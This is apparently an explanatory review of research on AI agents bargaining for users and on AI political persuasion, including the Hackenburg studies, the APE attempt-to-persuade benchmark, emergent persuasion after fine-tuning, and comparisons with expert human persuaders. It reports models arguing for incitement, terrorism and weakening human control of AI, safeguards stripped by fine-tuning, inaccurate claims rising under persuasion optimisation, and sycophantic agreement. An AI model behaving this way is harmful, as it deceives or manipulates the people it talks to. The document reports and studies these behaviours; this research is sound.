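The participants also ranked ten books themselves, so Anthropic could check how well the agents understood them. An agent agreed with its user about which of two books was better 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but an agent could still easily negotiate well and get its user the wrong book. Anthropic found that the markets fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their users, rather than because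 they traded badly. The second snowboard in Project Deal was the same kind of mistake.

Anthropic then reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again made more difference than the instructions. The reruns are better evidence than Project Deal itself, because the researchers controlled the instructions instead of relying on what participants happened to request.

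The Insider reports that agents told to be as ruthless as possible did slightly better, while more cooperative ones sometimes knowingly accepted a worse swap so that every participant would get a book. Accepting a worse swap counts as a failure if the score measures how well an agent served its own user, but it may not if the score measures how well the whole group did.

Suppose Ann most wants Ben's book and would also be fairly happy with Cleo's. If Ann and Ben swap, Ann gets her first choice, but Cleo is left with the book she came to give away. If Ben swaps with Cleo first and then with Ann, Ann gets her second choice and all three get a new book. The second arrangement is worse for Ann by her own ranking, but better when measured by how many people get a new book.

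An agent that gives up Ann's first choice may be doing what she would want, if she cares about her colleagues as Mark did. But if she has only asked for a good book, the agent is helping others by getting her a book she wants less, and she may never find out. A slightly better result for ruthless agents doesn't mean everyone would benefit from having one, because the swaps may be a social dilemma, in which everyone does worse when all the agents are ruthless than when all cooperate.

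A group can also do worse when each user has their own agent than when one agent serves everybody. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) found this in all four settings they studied, where simulated users had to share something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. The work came from Anthropic's fellowship programme and used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

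Some of the agents overrode other users' requests, which looks like excessive loyalty to their own users. But Paliskara and colleagues also saw teams stall as they grew, and agents make unsupported claims about other people. In the food orders, preventing agents from ordering until they had read their messages fixed more failed orders than retrying did. At least some of the failures therefore came from poor coordination, and a more generous agent that hadn't read its messages would probably have failed too. For the shared budget, appointing a team leader and stating clear priorities helped. A single agent avoids many of these problems because it decides for everybody, just as a model writing both sides of a conversation can make the characters agree.

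People who bargain with strangers through agents usually can't share an agent, so someone has to decide how hard each agent should push for its own user. According to The Insider, which cites the *Financial Times*, Anthropic has been asking law firms how lawyers press a client's interests while staying fair to the other side. It wants to know how insistent an agent should be, when the agent should check with its user, and how far it should trust other agents. One option it is considering is a document, signed by the user, listing what the agent may and may not do. Ann could use it to say whether her agent may settle for her second choice so that Cleo gets a book. Anthropic declined to comment on the report.

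## Political persuasion measured by change of opinion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured how much conversations with language models changed people's political opinions in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, an unusually large study published in *Science* in December 2025. In its three experiments, 19 models argued for 707 political positions with adults in the UK. The experiments involved 42,357 individuals, some of whom took part more than once, so the paper reports a total of 76,977 participants.

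### From opinions to a persuasive effect

Each participant got one position at random, rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 on three questions, and explained their view in writing. Most then talked to a model instructed to persuade them. Conversations could last two to ten turns and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. People in the control group mostly chatted with a model about something unrelated, such as dogs or working from home. Everyone then answered the same three questions again.

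The researchers compared the two groups' average agreement at the end. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both groups start at 58. Afterwards the people who heard the argument average 68, and the control group averages 59.5. The persuasive effect is

68 − 59.5 = 8.5 percentage points

The first group rose by 10 points, but the control group's rise suggests that 1.5 of those points would have come without any argument, which leaves an effect of 8.5 points. This is an average, so everyone may have moved a little or a few people may have moved a lot. It doesn't mean that 8.5% of people changed sides.

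This kind of control group can't rule out politeness as a reason for the change in opinion. Someone who has just been argued with for nine minutes may report more agreement than they feel, and nobody in the control group was under that pressure.

Reading a 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 raised agreement by 6.9 points, and talking to the model instead raised it by 3.6 points more. The experiments included no human persuaders, so they can't show whether the models did better than a skilled person would.

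### Size, personal details, instructions and training

Hackenburg and colleagues studied what makes a model more persuasive. The table gives their main estimates in percentage points, with the effect without the change in the middle column.

| Change | Effect without it | Added effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in training (predicted) | 10.6 | +1.6 |
| Details about the listener | 8.5 | +0.4 |
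| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic instruction to persuade | 8.3 | +2.3 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, open models | 7.3 | +0.3 (could be chance) |
| Reward model choosing replies, open models | 7.3 | +2.3 |
| Reward model choosing replies, commercial models | 9.8 | +0.6 |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same conversational training. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, moved opinion by 1.2 points, while Meta's Llama-3.1-405B moved it by 8.7. Among commercial models, which their developers had trained in different and undisclosed ways, size made no clear difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size. The researchers predict a smaller gain than that from a hundredfold increase in computing power, and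 they attribute the gap to OpenAI's later training.

Using personal details about the listener added less than a full point to the change in opinion in every version tested, a smaller effect than many people have feared. The details included the listener's starting opinion and reasons, age, gender, ideology and party. The researchers tried giving these to the model, training it on conversations that included them, and adding them to the reward model's input. Every model could already adapt to what the person said during the conversation, so the result only shows that having more information in advance adds little.

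The best instruction made models 27% more persuasive, and training for persuasion raised the effect by as much as 51%. The largest gain was for the small model Llama-3.1-8B, whose effect rose from 5.9 to 9.0 points. For commercial models, the same method added 0.6 points to an effect of 9.8, or about 6%. Llama can run on a single graphics processor, yet training put it slightly ahead of the August 2024 GPT-4o, which scored 8.6 in the same experiment. People can therefore use a persuader of that quality without having access to a company's largest model or accepting its safeguards.

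### Choosing the next reply

The persuasion training used two methods. In the first, models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. Their conversations became more accurate but not measurably more persuasive.

The second method used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained on 56,283 conversations with people whose opinions they had measured before and after. It learned to predict from a partial conversation how persuasive the whole conversation would be. At each turn, the model talking to the participant drafted 12 possible replies, or 20 in the last experiment, and the participant saw only the one that the reward model scored highest.

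This setup separates pursuing a goal from producing fluent dialogue more cleanly than most of the experiments with role-play or bargaining. The same model writes all the drafts from the same instructions, so any of them would probably pass as a sensible reply. A second model then selects among them by their expected effect on the listener. This selection makes the system as a whole better at pursuing its goal, but it doesn't change the model that writes the drafts, whose replies would be no more persuasive than before if used without it.

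Lewis and colleagues' 2017 negotiator also chose among its own drafts, but it scored them by simulating the rest of the negotiation. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model predicts the outcome directly. It learned from outcomes with real people, not from a language model's ratings as the reward model in Sotopia-RL did. New participants then tested the choices made with Hackenburg and colleagues' model, so a lenient judge can't explain the gain.

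Choosing among drafts can help only if the drafts differ. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models produce more uniform replies, which would explain why the reward model made them less of an improvement in persuasion. The reward model also always chose among drafts written under one strategy, such as telling a story. Letting it switch strategy in the middle of a conversation might have made the models more persuasive.

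### More claims, more persuasion

The most persuasive conversations were full of facts, or statements that sounded like facts. The researchers had GPT-4o count the *fact-checkable claims* in each conversation, meaning statements that someone could look up, and called the total *information density*, or claim density. On a sample of 198 messages, GPT-4o's counts correlated at 0.87 with the average count of two professional fact-checkers.

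The table shows the last experiment, in which each conversation used one of eight instructions. The effects are relative to the basic instruction.

| Instruction to the model | Claims per conversation | Difference in effect |
|---|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence | 21.8 | +2.8 |
| Use any of the strategies | 12.4 | +1.9 |
| Argue as in a parliamentary debate | 12.8 | +1.2 |
| Be as persuasive as you can (basic) | 4.3 | 0 |
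| Tell stories | 6.9 | −0.8 |
| Show that other people agree | 12.0 | −0.9 |
| Appeal to the listener's moral values | 2.1 | −1.8 |
| Draw out the listener's views first | 2.4 | −3.5 |

Across all the experiments, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that claim density explains 44% of the variability in persuasive effect between conditions, such as different models or instructions, and 75% when only the commercial models are counted. These percentages don't measure why any particular person changed their mind.

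The paper calls claim density a key mechanism. That may be right, but the experiments randomly assigned instructions and models, which then affected the number of claims. Telling a model to use evidence can also make its arguments more confident, organised or relevant, and any of these could persuade people. To isolate the effect of claim density, researchers would have to vary the number of claims while keeping the rest of the argument the same.

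Two of the paper's results suggest that the number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasion. Telling models to show that other people agree produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic instruction, but slightly less persuasion. The reward model added 2.3 points to the open models' persuasive effect but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 of those points. The reward model presumably also selected for better claims, or for something other than claims.

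People's own impressions do fit the researchers' account. The approaches that persuaded more also tended to leave participants feeling that they had learned more.

### The cost in accuracy

A second version of GPT-4o, with web search, checked all 466,769 claims and scored each from 0 to 100. On the sample that the fact-checkers also scored, its ratings correlated with theirs at 0.84. The researchers count claims that scored above 50 as accurate, which is a fairly low threshold, and 81% of the claims met it.

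Models were less accurate when they were more persuasive. When instructed to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 GPT-4o made claims that were 62% accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. It also made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten, so a typical listener would have heard nine or ten inaccurate claims instead of about two. That version of GPT-4o was 12.5 percentage points less accurate than its less persuasive predecessor. The reward model also lowered the open models' accuracy, but only by 2.2 points.

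The evidence does not show that the false claims were what persuaded people. When Llama-3.1-405B was told to make up information, its effect was 0.7 points lower than with the ordinary instruction to use facts, a difference that could be due to chance. This is a weak test, because the share of accurate claims fell by only 2.5 points. A comparison across all conditions is more informative. For a given total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive, and in two of four analyses they were clearly less persuasive.

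The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped run the study, warns in its summary, *How do AI models persuade?*, against concluding from the results that inaccurate claims persuade better. It suggests instead that a model pressed for more and more facts runs out of reliable ones and turns to weaker material, which would make the inaccuracy a by-product of the number of claims.

The loss of accuracy is a problem either way. Most people would expect a model that argues for a policy to tell the truth about it, but the reward model had learned to predict only change of opinion. Truthfulness was at best an implicit goal, and the selection process did not check for it. The price rewards for bargaining agents had the same problem, since a bluff could earn as much reward as an honest argument.

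Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instruction, training and personal details. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations with the most promising combinations. The effect in those conversations was 15.9 points, against an average of 9.4, and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. These conversations averaged 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation.

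### One month later

In the first experiment, the researchers asked participants for their opinions again a month later. The estimates cover two sets of conversations with GPT-4o and a persuasive message it wrote.

| Form of persuasion | Effect at once | Effect after a month | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, first set | 8.8 | 3.2 | 36% |
| Conversation, second set | 9.0 | 3.8 | 42% |
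| Written message | 6.1 | 3.0 | 50% |

Part of the effect lasted, which makes it unlikely that participants were only being polite. But after a month most of it had gone, along with nearly all of conversation's advantage over the written message, which fell from 2.8 points to 0.2 in the first set. The estimate for the message after a month is imprecise, so conversation may have kept more of its lead. Even so, the immediate results alone overstate conversation's lasting advantage over writing.

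The follow-up did not test whether the extra persuasion from choosing replies with the reward model lasts, because it covered only the first experiment, which ran before the reward model existed. Someone judging a campaign would care more about lasting change than about an opinion recorded seconds after the chat.

People might not have these conversations outside an experiment. The participants were paid and had signed up for a study, although they could stop after two turns. AISI notes that the strongest effects came from long, fact-heavy discussions, and that it is unclear how many people would choose to have them. The sample also wasn't representative of the UK, though weighting it by age, sex and education barely changed the main results.

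### Trying to persuade

A persuasive effect measures how well a model persuaded people when told to, but not what it would agree to argue for. Researchers could not ethically test that willingness by having models talk real people into violence.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, score attempts to persuade. They define an attempt as any content with the apparent goal of shaping, reinforcing or changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it works. They reason that an argument that fails with one listener may succeed with another, and that a model can easily repeat it to many people.

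The Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE) covers 600 statements in six groups of 100. Two groups are harmless facts and harmless opinions. The others are controversial political views, conspiracy theories, statements in favour of weakening human control over AI, and incitements to acts such as murder, torture and human trafficking. The test instructs the model to persuade a user, played by GPT-4o, who initially disbelieves the statement. The two talk for three rounds. A separate copy of GPT-4o then judges whether each of the model's messages was an attempt to persuade, while a smaller model checks for refusals.

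A simulated listener is less of a weakness here than in a test of persuasive effect, because the score depends on what the model writes and the listener only has to give it something to reply to. The listener still has some effect, since changing it from GPT-4o to Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered GPT-4o's refusals on the worst topics from 28% to 19%.

All the models tried to persuade on harmless topics. When the topic was incitement to serious harm, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet refused almost every time in the first round, while Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade in around 30% of cases and GPT-4o in 59 of 100. In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for joining the terrorist group ISIS after the user had called its actions harmful and destructive.

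GPT-4o refused all 100 times when the user asked for direct help with the same acts. Its safeguards evidently blocked requests for help with a crime much more reliably than instructions to persuade someone else to commit one. Kowal and colleagues also removed GPT-4o's safeguards using OpenAI's customer fine-tuning service, and its refusal rate on these topics fell to between 0% and 2%.

Whether a message is an attempt to persuade is a matter of judgment. Three researchers labelled a sample of messages, and GPT-4o agreed with their majority verdict 84% of the time overall and 77% of the time on the most harmful topics. Agreement on ordinary conversations is probably higher, because the sample deliberately included many borderline cases and left out refusals, which are easy to recognise. GPT-4o's attempt rate on the most harmful topics ranged from 56% to 65% depending on which of five models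 was the judge. These figures don't measure how strong an attempt is. When the researchers asked the judge to rate messages on a 100-point scale, it repeatedly gave certain numbers, such as 85, so they used a yes-or-no judgment instead.

A model that argues for anything has a high attempt rate but may convince nobody, while a very persuasive model may refuse. A measured persuasive effect can also be low because the model refused to make the argument. Estimating the danger from a model requires both figures for the same topics, but only the attempt rate is available for the worst topics. The published rates are also for models from 2024 and 2025, so they are a poor guide to what newer models would do.

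### Persuasion that nobody asked for

APE tells models to persuade, so a high score shows that a model follows a bad instruction. It would be more worrying if a model tried to persuade without being told to. *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) looked for this by running the same test without the instruction.

The model, Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B, still attempted to persuade users. When a user doubted a harmless fact, it argued for the fact 91% of the time. This rate is not worrying, because the definition counts correcting a mistake as an attempt. The model also argued for 23% of the conspiracy theories, but for none of the incitements to serious harm.

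Chang and colleagues then trained the model on about 1,000 arguments for harmless claims, having removed every argument that was meant to deceive. They trained another copy on the responses of an "evil" character. These are the rates of unprompted attempts in the first round:

| Topic | Original model | Trained on harmless persuasion | Trained on "evil" responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% | 70% |
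| Weakening human control of AI | 25% | 33% | 59% |
| Incitement to serious harm | 0% | 4% | 82% |

The middle column matters most for developers, who may have good reasons to train a persuasive model, such as selling products. Training on harmless examples was enough to make this model argue for conspiracy theories much more often. The original model usually gave both sides of a question, while the trained version tended to pick a side and defend it.

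Every training example paired a claim with an argument for it, so the model may have learned to argue for whatever claim is under discussion rather than to want to persuade. The rise to 4% on the worst topics is also only four statements out of 100, from one small model and one training run. The researchers also tried adding patterns to the model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as flattery or persuasiveness, but this did not reliably produce more attempts to persuade.

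Models give ordinary advice more often than they argue about conspiracy theories. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) took 40 questions from Reddit on marketing, politics, mental health and general explanations. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered them in conversations with simulated users. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also marked which of 40 persuasive techniques each reply contained.

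The study found at least one technique in 7,654 of the models' 7,657 replies, compared with 63% of popular human replies to the same Reddit posts. The models appealed to logic in 69% of their replies. People did so in 23% of theirs and relied more on negative emotions and personal experience. Over half of the models' replies on mental health contained encouragement.

These numbers sound alarming mainly because the list of techniques is so broad. Any reply that gives a reason for its advice contains an appeal to logic, and advice without reasons would usually be worse. Longer replies also have more room for techniques, and a Reddit comment can be a single line. The count is therefore weak evidence of whether the models were trying to persuade users of a particular view. It also can't measure whether they succeeded, because there were no real users whose opinions could change.

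Models routinely give reasons, figures and evidence, much like the style that worked best in the political experiments. Poungpeth and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why people find models persuasive and regard them as impartial. Hackenburg and colleagues' design could test the idea if participants discussed a political question with a model that had no instruction to persuade them. The researchers would then check whether participants' opinions had moved in a consistent direction compared with the control group's.

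## AI against expert persuaders, for opinions and for donations

The 2025 experiments on political persuasion had no human persuaders, so they couldn't show whether a skilled person would have done better than the models. Several of the same researchers have since tested this in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people. The team preregistered all four experiments, publishing its planned analyses before collecting any data. The paper first appeared in June 2026, and a revised version followed in November.

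Three of the experiments measured changes of opinion much as in 2025, with the same kind of control group. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes and were about UK policy positions, such as keeping the monarchy or banning social media for under-16s. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or a model. The fourth measured how much of a real payment people gave to charity.

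The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the opinion experiments, all six had instructions to lead with facts and evidence, the approach that had worked best in 2025.

### The human persuaders

The weakest human group were ordinary crowd workers from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The second group qualified through a four-round tournament, in which 1,154 crowd workers held 9,475 conversations and roughly the top tenth went through. The third group were competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted for the positions they expected to do best with, and everyone else argued the same ones. The last group were professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had held a median of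 about 10,000 conversations each in their careers.

In every group except the ordinary crowd workers, the four best persuaders won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, averaging a little over £8, that depended on how they did compared with the AI. The table shows effects as percentage-point increases in agreement over the control group.

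| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours' practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours' paid research, 1.5 hours' practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

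The first three groups took part in Study 1 and the canvassers in Study 3. The AI moved opinion by about 13 points, and even the debaters had only about two thirds of that effect. The canvassers had far more experience than the tournament winners but did no better. Their experience was in raising money, usually not by typing, and may not have helped much with arguing about the state pension age.

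Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that any individual debater matched the AI. The best individual estimate in the first two studies was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Each debater held only about 20 conversations, which is too few to measure one person well, so the analysis pulls individual estimates towards the group's average. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance if every debater had equalled the AI.

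More people dropped out of conversations with humans than with the AI in Studies 1 and 2, which could have distorted the comparison. But the AI kept its lead even under pessimistic assumptions about the people who left. The lead was largest among those who began by disagreeing, at 8.7 points for someone at the 25th percentile of starting agreement and 3.7 points at the 75th.

Debaters train to impress judges who hear both sides, rather than to change the mind of the person they are talking to. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested a model in judged debates, the setting more familiar to them. Llama 3.1 405B took part in 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters, and five people judged each debate without knowing who had written what. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters. Judges gave it higher marks than the human debaters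 for clarity and confidence, but about the same for convincingness and evidence.

This much more even result may be due more to the model's age than to the scoring method. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, the same Llama model moved opinion by 8.7 points, close to the 8.3 points that the elite debaters later achieved. The comparison is rough because the studies covered different positions, but it suggests that Llama was about as persuasive as good debaters by either measure and that newer models have since surpassed them.

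### Coaching the debaters

Debaters might learn from an AI that beats them, as chess and Go players have. In Study 2, 43 of the elite debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and review their own earlier conversations. For each conversation, they could see how far it had moved the other person and what the AI would have written at any point. They then argued the same positions again with new participants.

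After coaching, the AI still led by 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 before. The 6.0 differs from the 4.6 in the table because this analysis compares each group only with the AI conversations from its own study. The debaters themselves improved by about 1 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), so coaching may have had no effect, and even a 2.5-point improvement would not have closed the gap. Any improvement could also have come from practice alone, because no debaters returned without coaching.

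The debaters started to write more like the AI. Their messages became 19% longer, and they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. But that was only 1.6 more claims, on top of about 3, while the AI made about 37.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that training people does not appear to close the gap. That is fair for eight hours of coaching, but it applies less to what a profession could learn from these systems over several years, and even less to what people could do if they were allowed to prepare text in advance.

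### Holding the AI to human length and speed

In Study 1, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply and averaged 54 words. The AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. Study 2 therefore included a version of the AI that had to match human length and speed, with targets of 51 words and 92 seconds per message.

The delay was easy to impose, because the software could simply hold each message back. Length was harder, since some models overshot a word limit and others undershot it. The researchers corrected for this by giving each model a new target every day:

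*new target* = (*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of the planned conversations already finished. Suppose the debaters average 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations. Its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. If it averages 45 words over the rest, its final average will be 51. This matches the AI's average length to the debaters', though individual messages may still differ in length.

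The limit reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points and removed its lead over the coached debaters. The difference between them was 0.0, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

This is better evidence about volume than the 2025 link between the number of claims and persuasion, because here the researchers assigned the limit at random. People rated the limited AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, but only 6 to 7 points lower on feeling understood and enjoying the conversation. It also seemed more human to them. So the limit mostly seems to have removed information, or at least the impression of it.

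How much of the drop came from length and how much from speed is still unclear, because the limit changed both. Long messages have room for more facts, but a quick reply may also hold someone's attention, and a message that would take a debater more than eight minutes to write may look like mastery of the subject when it arrives within a second. Testing long messages that arrive after 92 seconds and short ones that arrive at once would separate these explanations. If the AI kept its lead with long, slow messages, length would be the better explanation.

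A word limit also restricts what a message can do, since 51 words leave hardly any room to answer an objection and then develop a new argument. The limited AI still used an information-heavy strategy that earlier research had found best for long messages. A different strategy might have suited short messages better, so an AI held to human speed might do better than tie with the debaters.

The counts of claims don't fit the volume explanation perfectly either. Across the groups, the number of claims on a logarithmic scale explained 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect, so equal ratios of claims should have equal effects. Going from 37 claims to the limited AI's 12 went with a loss of 4.2 points. Going from 12 to the coached debaters' 4 or 5 should therefore have lost roughly another 3.5, but they were no less persuasive than the limited AI. Perhaps the human debaters persuaded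 more with each claim, or did something useful that a count of claims misses. The paper's regression gives some support for this, because when it includes the limited AI, human persuaders come out 1.4 points ahead for a given number of claims, although that could be chance.

Some of the AI's advantage came from typing speed. The chat software blocked copying and pasting, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. This kept AI-written text out of the human conversations, but a campaign worker who could paste from a file of prepared paragraphs could send 300 words almost as fast as a model. Speech would also narrow the difference, since a person speaking at an ordinary 150 words a minute says about 230 words in 92 seconds.

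### Real money for Save the Children

People can report an opinion without giving up any money, but in Study 4 donations came out of participants' own £1 bonus. After a conversation that typically lasted ten minutes, they could donate any part of the bonus to Save the Children and keep the rest.

The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. They earned £140 an hour and competed for the same prizes as before. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had done best in the earlier studies. The researchers instructed it to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, because *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* had found this more effective for prompting action than conversations packed with general information. The control group again had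 a neutral conversation with an AI and then got the same chance to donate.

In the revised paper, the AI raised the share of a £1 bonus that participants donated by 21.3 percentage points over the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6, or about 21p and 7p per person. The June version estimated 17.2 and 6.4 points, so its summary described the AI as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers. The revised estimates make it more than three times as effective.

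That ratio compares *added* donations. If the control group had given 40p on average (an invented figure), people who talked to the AI would have given about 61p and those who talked to a canvasser about 47p, only 1.3 times as much for the AI. The ratio is also imprecise because its denominator, the canvassers' effect, is small and uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0 to 12.8p in the June version. The difference between the AI and the canvassers was much clearer. It was 10.8p in June, with an interval from 6.4p to 15.1p, and nearly 15p on the revised estimates.

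The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. Even if each extra donor had given the full £1, that would have added only 6p per person, so much of the difference must have come from larger gifts. In the June version, the average gift among donors was 12.9p higher with the AI.

Participants also rated their partner on seven ways of encouraging a donation, such as stirring emotion or helping them make a definite plan to give. The AI scored higher on all seven, although its instructions mentioned only one. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as a sign of broad ability. But someone who has just given generously may think well of everything their partner did, so we can't tell from the ratings which methods worked.

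The result is a fair comparison between one firm's canvassers, communicating by text, and the best available model using a strategy selected in earlier experiments. It is less clear whether the result applies to AI and human fundraising in general. AppcoUK's past donors gave an average of about £36 of their own money, and its canvassers may be better at soliciting such gifts than at persuading people to donate part of a £1 windfall.

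### Advice without a goal to persuade

A model may not raise any money if nobody instructs it to. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, some participants discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some had no discussion. Both kinds of adviser received instructions that described the decision but did not ask them to push for a donation.

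People who talked to ChatGPT pledged £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences was statistically significant. An effect as large as the one in Study 4, a fifth of the money, would have been about £20 here, and an experiment of this size would very probably have detected it.

Yet participants found ChatGPT far more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers. It also wrote about eight times as many words (525 per conversation, against 65), so writing more evidently isn't enough on its own to change what people do. ChatGPT mostly agreed with people, affirming their plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

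When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity every one of the 20 times. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' average. The model's stated preference was therefore a poor predictor of what it would argue for in conversation.

The instruction to persuade is a plausible explanation for the difference in results, but the comparison can't prove it because the two experiments differ in several other ways. For example, people may give up £1 more easily than £97, and those in the lottery knew that their adviser was an AI.

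### Why simulated donors are so generous

In the charity benchmark that Chen and colleagues used, between 85% and 97% of simulated donors gave something, depending on the model and the form of the conversation. These rates don't show that the benchmark's persuaders were better than those in Study 4.

First, the simulated donation rate is a raw rate, with no control group to show how many of the simulated donors would have given after a chat about something else. Study 4's figures, by contrast, are differences from a control group.

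The simulated donors also had no real money to lose, unlike the people in Study 4, whose donations reduced what they took home. GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model, played each donor from a short description of a personality and a decision-making style. When it "gave" 70 cents of a $2 payment, it was writing what such a character might plausibly say in a conversation about helping children.

Even the size of the gifts depended partly on the rules of the simulation. Each conversation ended at the first valid donation, so a persuader that opened with a small sum could be stuck with it. The tool interface raised gifts by 16 to 21 cents where it avoided an early mention of less than $1 that the same model made without it. Where neither version mentioned a small sum, the interface made little difference or slightly reduced gifts. Avoiding a low opening figure may be good fundraising, but a human fundraiser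 who is offered a small gift can usually ask for more.

Success rates vary widely between simulations. *A Thousand Faces* (2026) tested the same persuasion methods on four benchmarks with simulated listeners. With DeepSeek as persuader, listener and judge, the best method succeeded 37% of the time on the paper's own benchmark and between 89% and 100% on the other three. The benchmarks also use different situations and rules, so the listeners may not account for the whole gap. But a success rate that can change by more than 50 points between benchmarks is weak evidence of how many real people would agree.

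Simulated listeners may still be useful for ranking methods. The most elaborate method came first on all four benchmarks, although on one of them every method scored above 98%, so their scores barely differed. These results don't establish whether the order would hold for people, but Study 4 shows one way to check.

### Beyond a paid text chat

The experiments measured effects on people who had already agreed to talk. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses an older distinction from political science between receiving a message and accepting it. Paid participants receive the message almost by definition. If, for illustration, only one in 20 people approached would spend 14 minutes discussing the monarchy with a chatbot, a 13-point effect on those who did would average about 0.65 points across everyone approached.

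Bloomberg Opinion's *AI is getting dangerously good at political persuasion* (2025) raised this objection to the earlier study, noting that the researchers had to pay people to join. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also accepts that the models are persuasive but argues that turning this into real influence may be harder. Hackenburg and colleagues largely agree, noting that a message's reach tends to vary far more than its persuasiveness.

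The difficulty of reaching people doesn't favor the human persuaders, who would have the same trouble getting strangers to chat, but it affects how much the AI's lead matters. A canvasser on a doorstep may get a hearing where a chatbot's message goes unread. However, a company can run thousands of chatbots at once, and their 14-minute conversations don't each have to be worth £140 an hour.

In September 2026 the researchers followed up with participants, typically 10 months after the conversations in Studies 1 and 2 and about 5 months after those in the other studies. Opinion changes had shrunk substantially, whether the persuader had been a person or a model. People from Study 4 received another £1 and the same choice, and the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but it may be the more important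 result for a charity that depends on monthly donors.

All the human persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. A friend, family doctor or local councillor starts with trust that debaters and models lack, and the revised paper acknowledges that the AI's advantage may not extend to such people. The persuaders also faced no later consequences for pushing too hard. A canvasser who works the same streets every year, or a colleague who will need another favour next month, has a reason to leave people feeling well treated. Scoring a single anonymous chat by opinion or the amount donated doesn't measure whether the persuader did so.

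## Shared resources and public goods: whether models cooperate

Neighbours who share a well have to live with the results of how they treat each other. Researchers use games with fixed rules to study how models handle such social dilemmas.

Suppose four players in a public goods game have 20 tokens each. Each privately decides how many to put into a pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally, so a player who contributes *c* tokens ends with

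20 − *c* + 1.6 × (everyone's contributions) / 4

If each player contributes either everything or nothing, these are the possible results:

| Players who contribute | Each contributor ends with | Each other player ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

Each contributed token gives 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including the contributor. A player who contributes all 20 therefore ends up with 12 fewer tokens than by keeping them, whatever the others do, but the group's total rises by 12. A player who keeps everything and still takes a share of the pot is a *free rider*. The highest individual score in the table, 44, goes to a lone free rider.

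### GovSim: five agents and a lake

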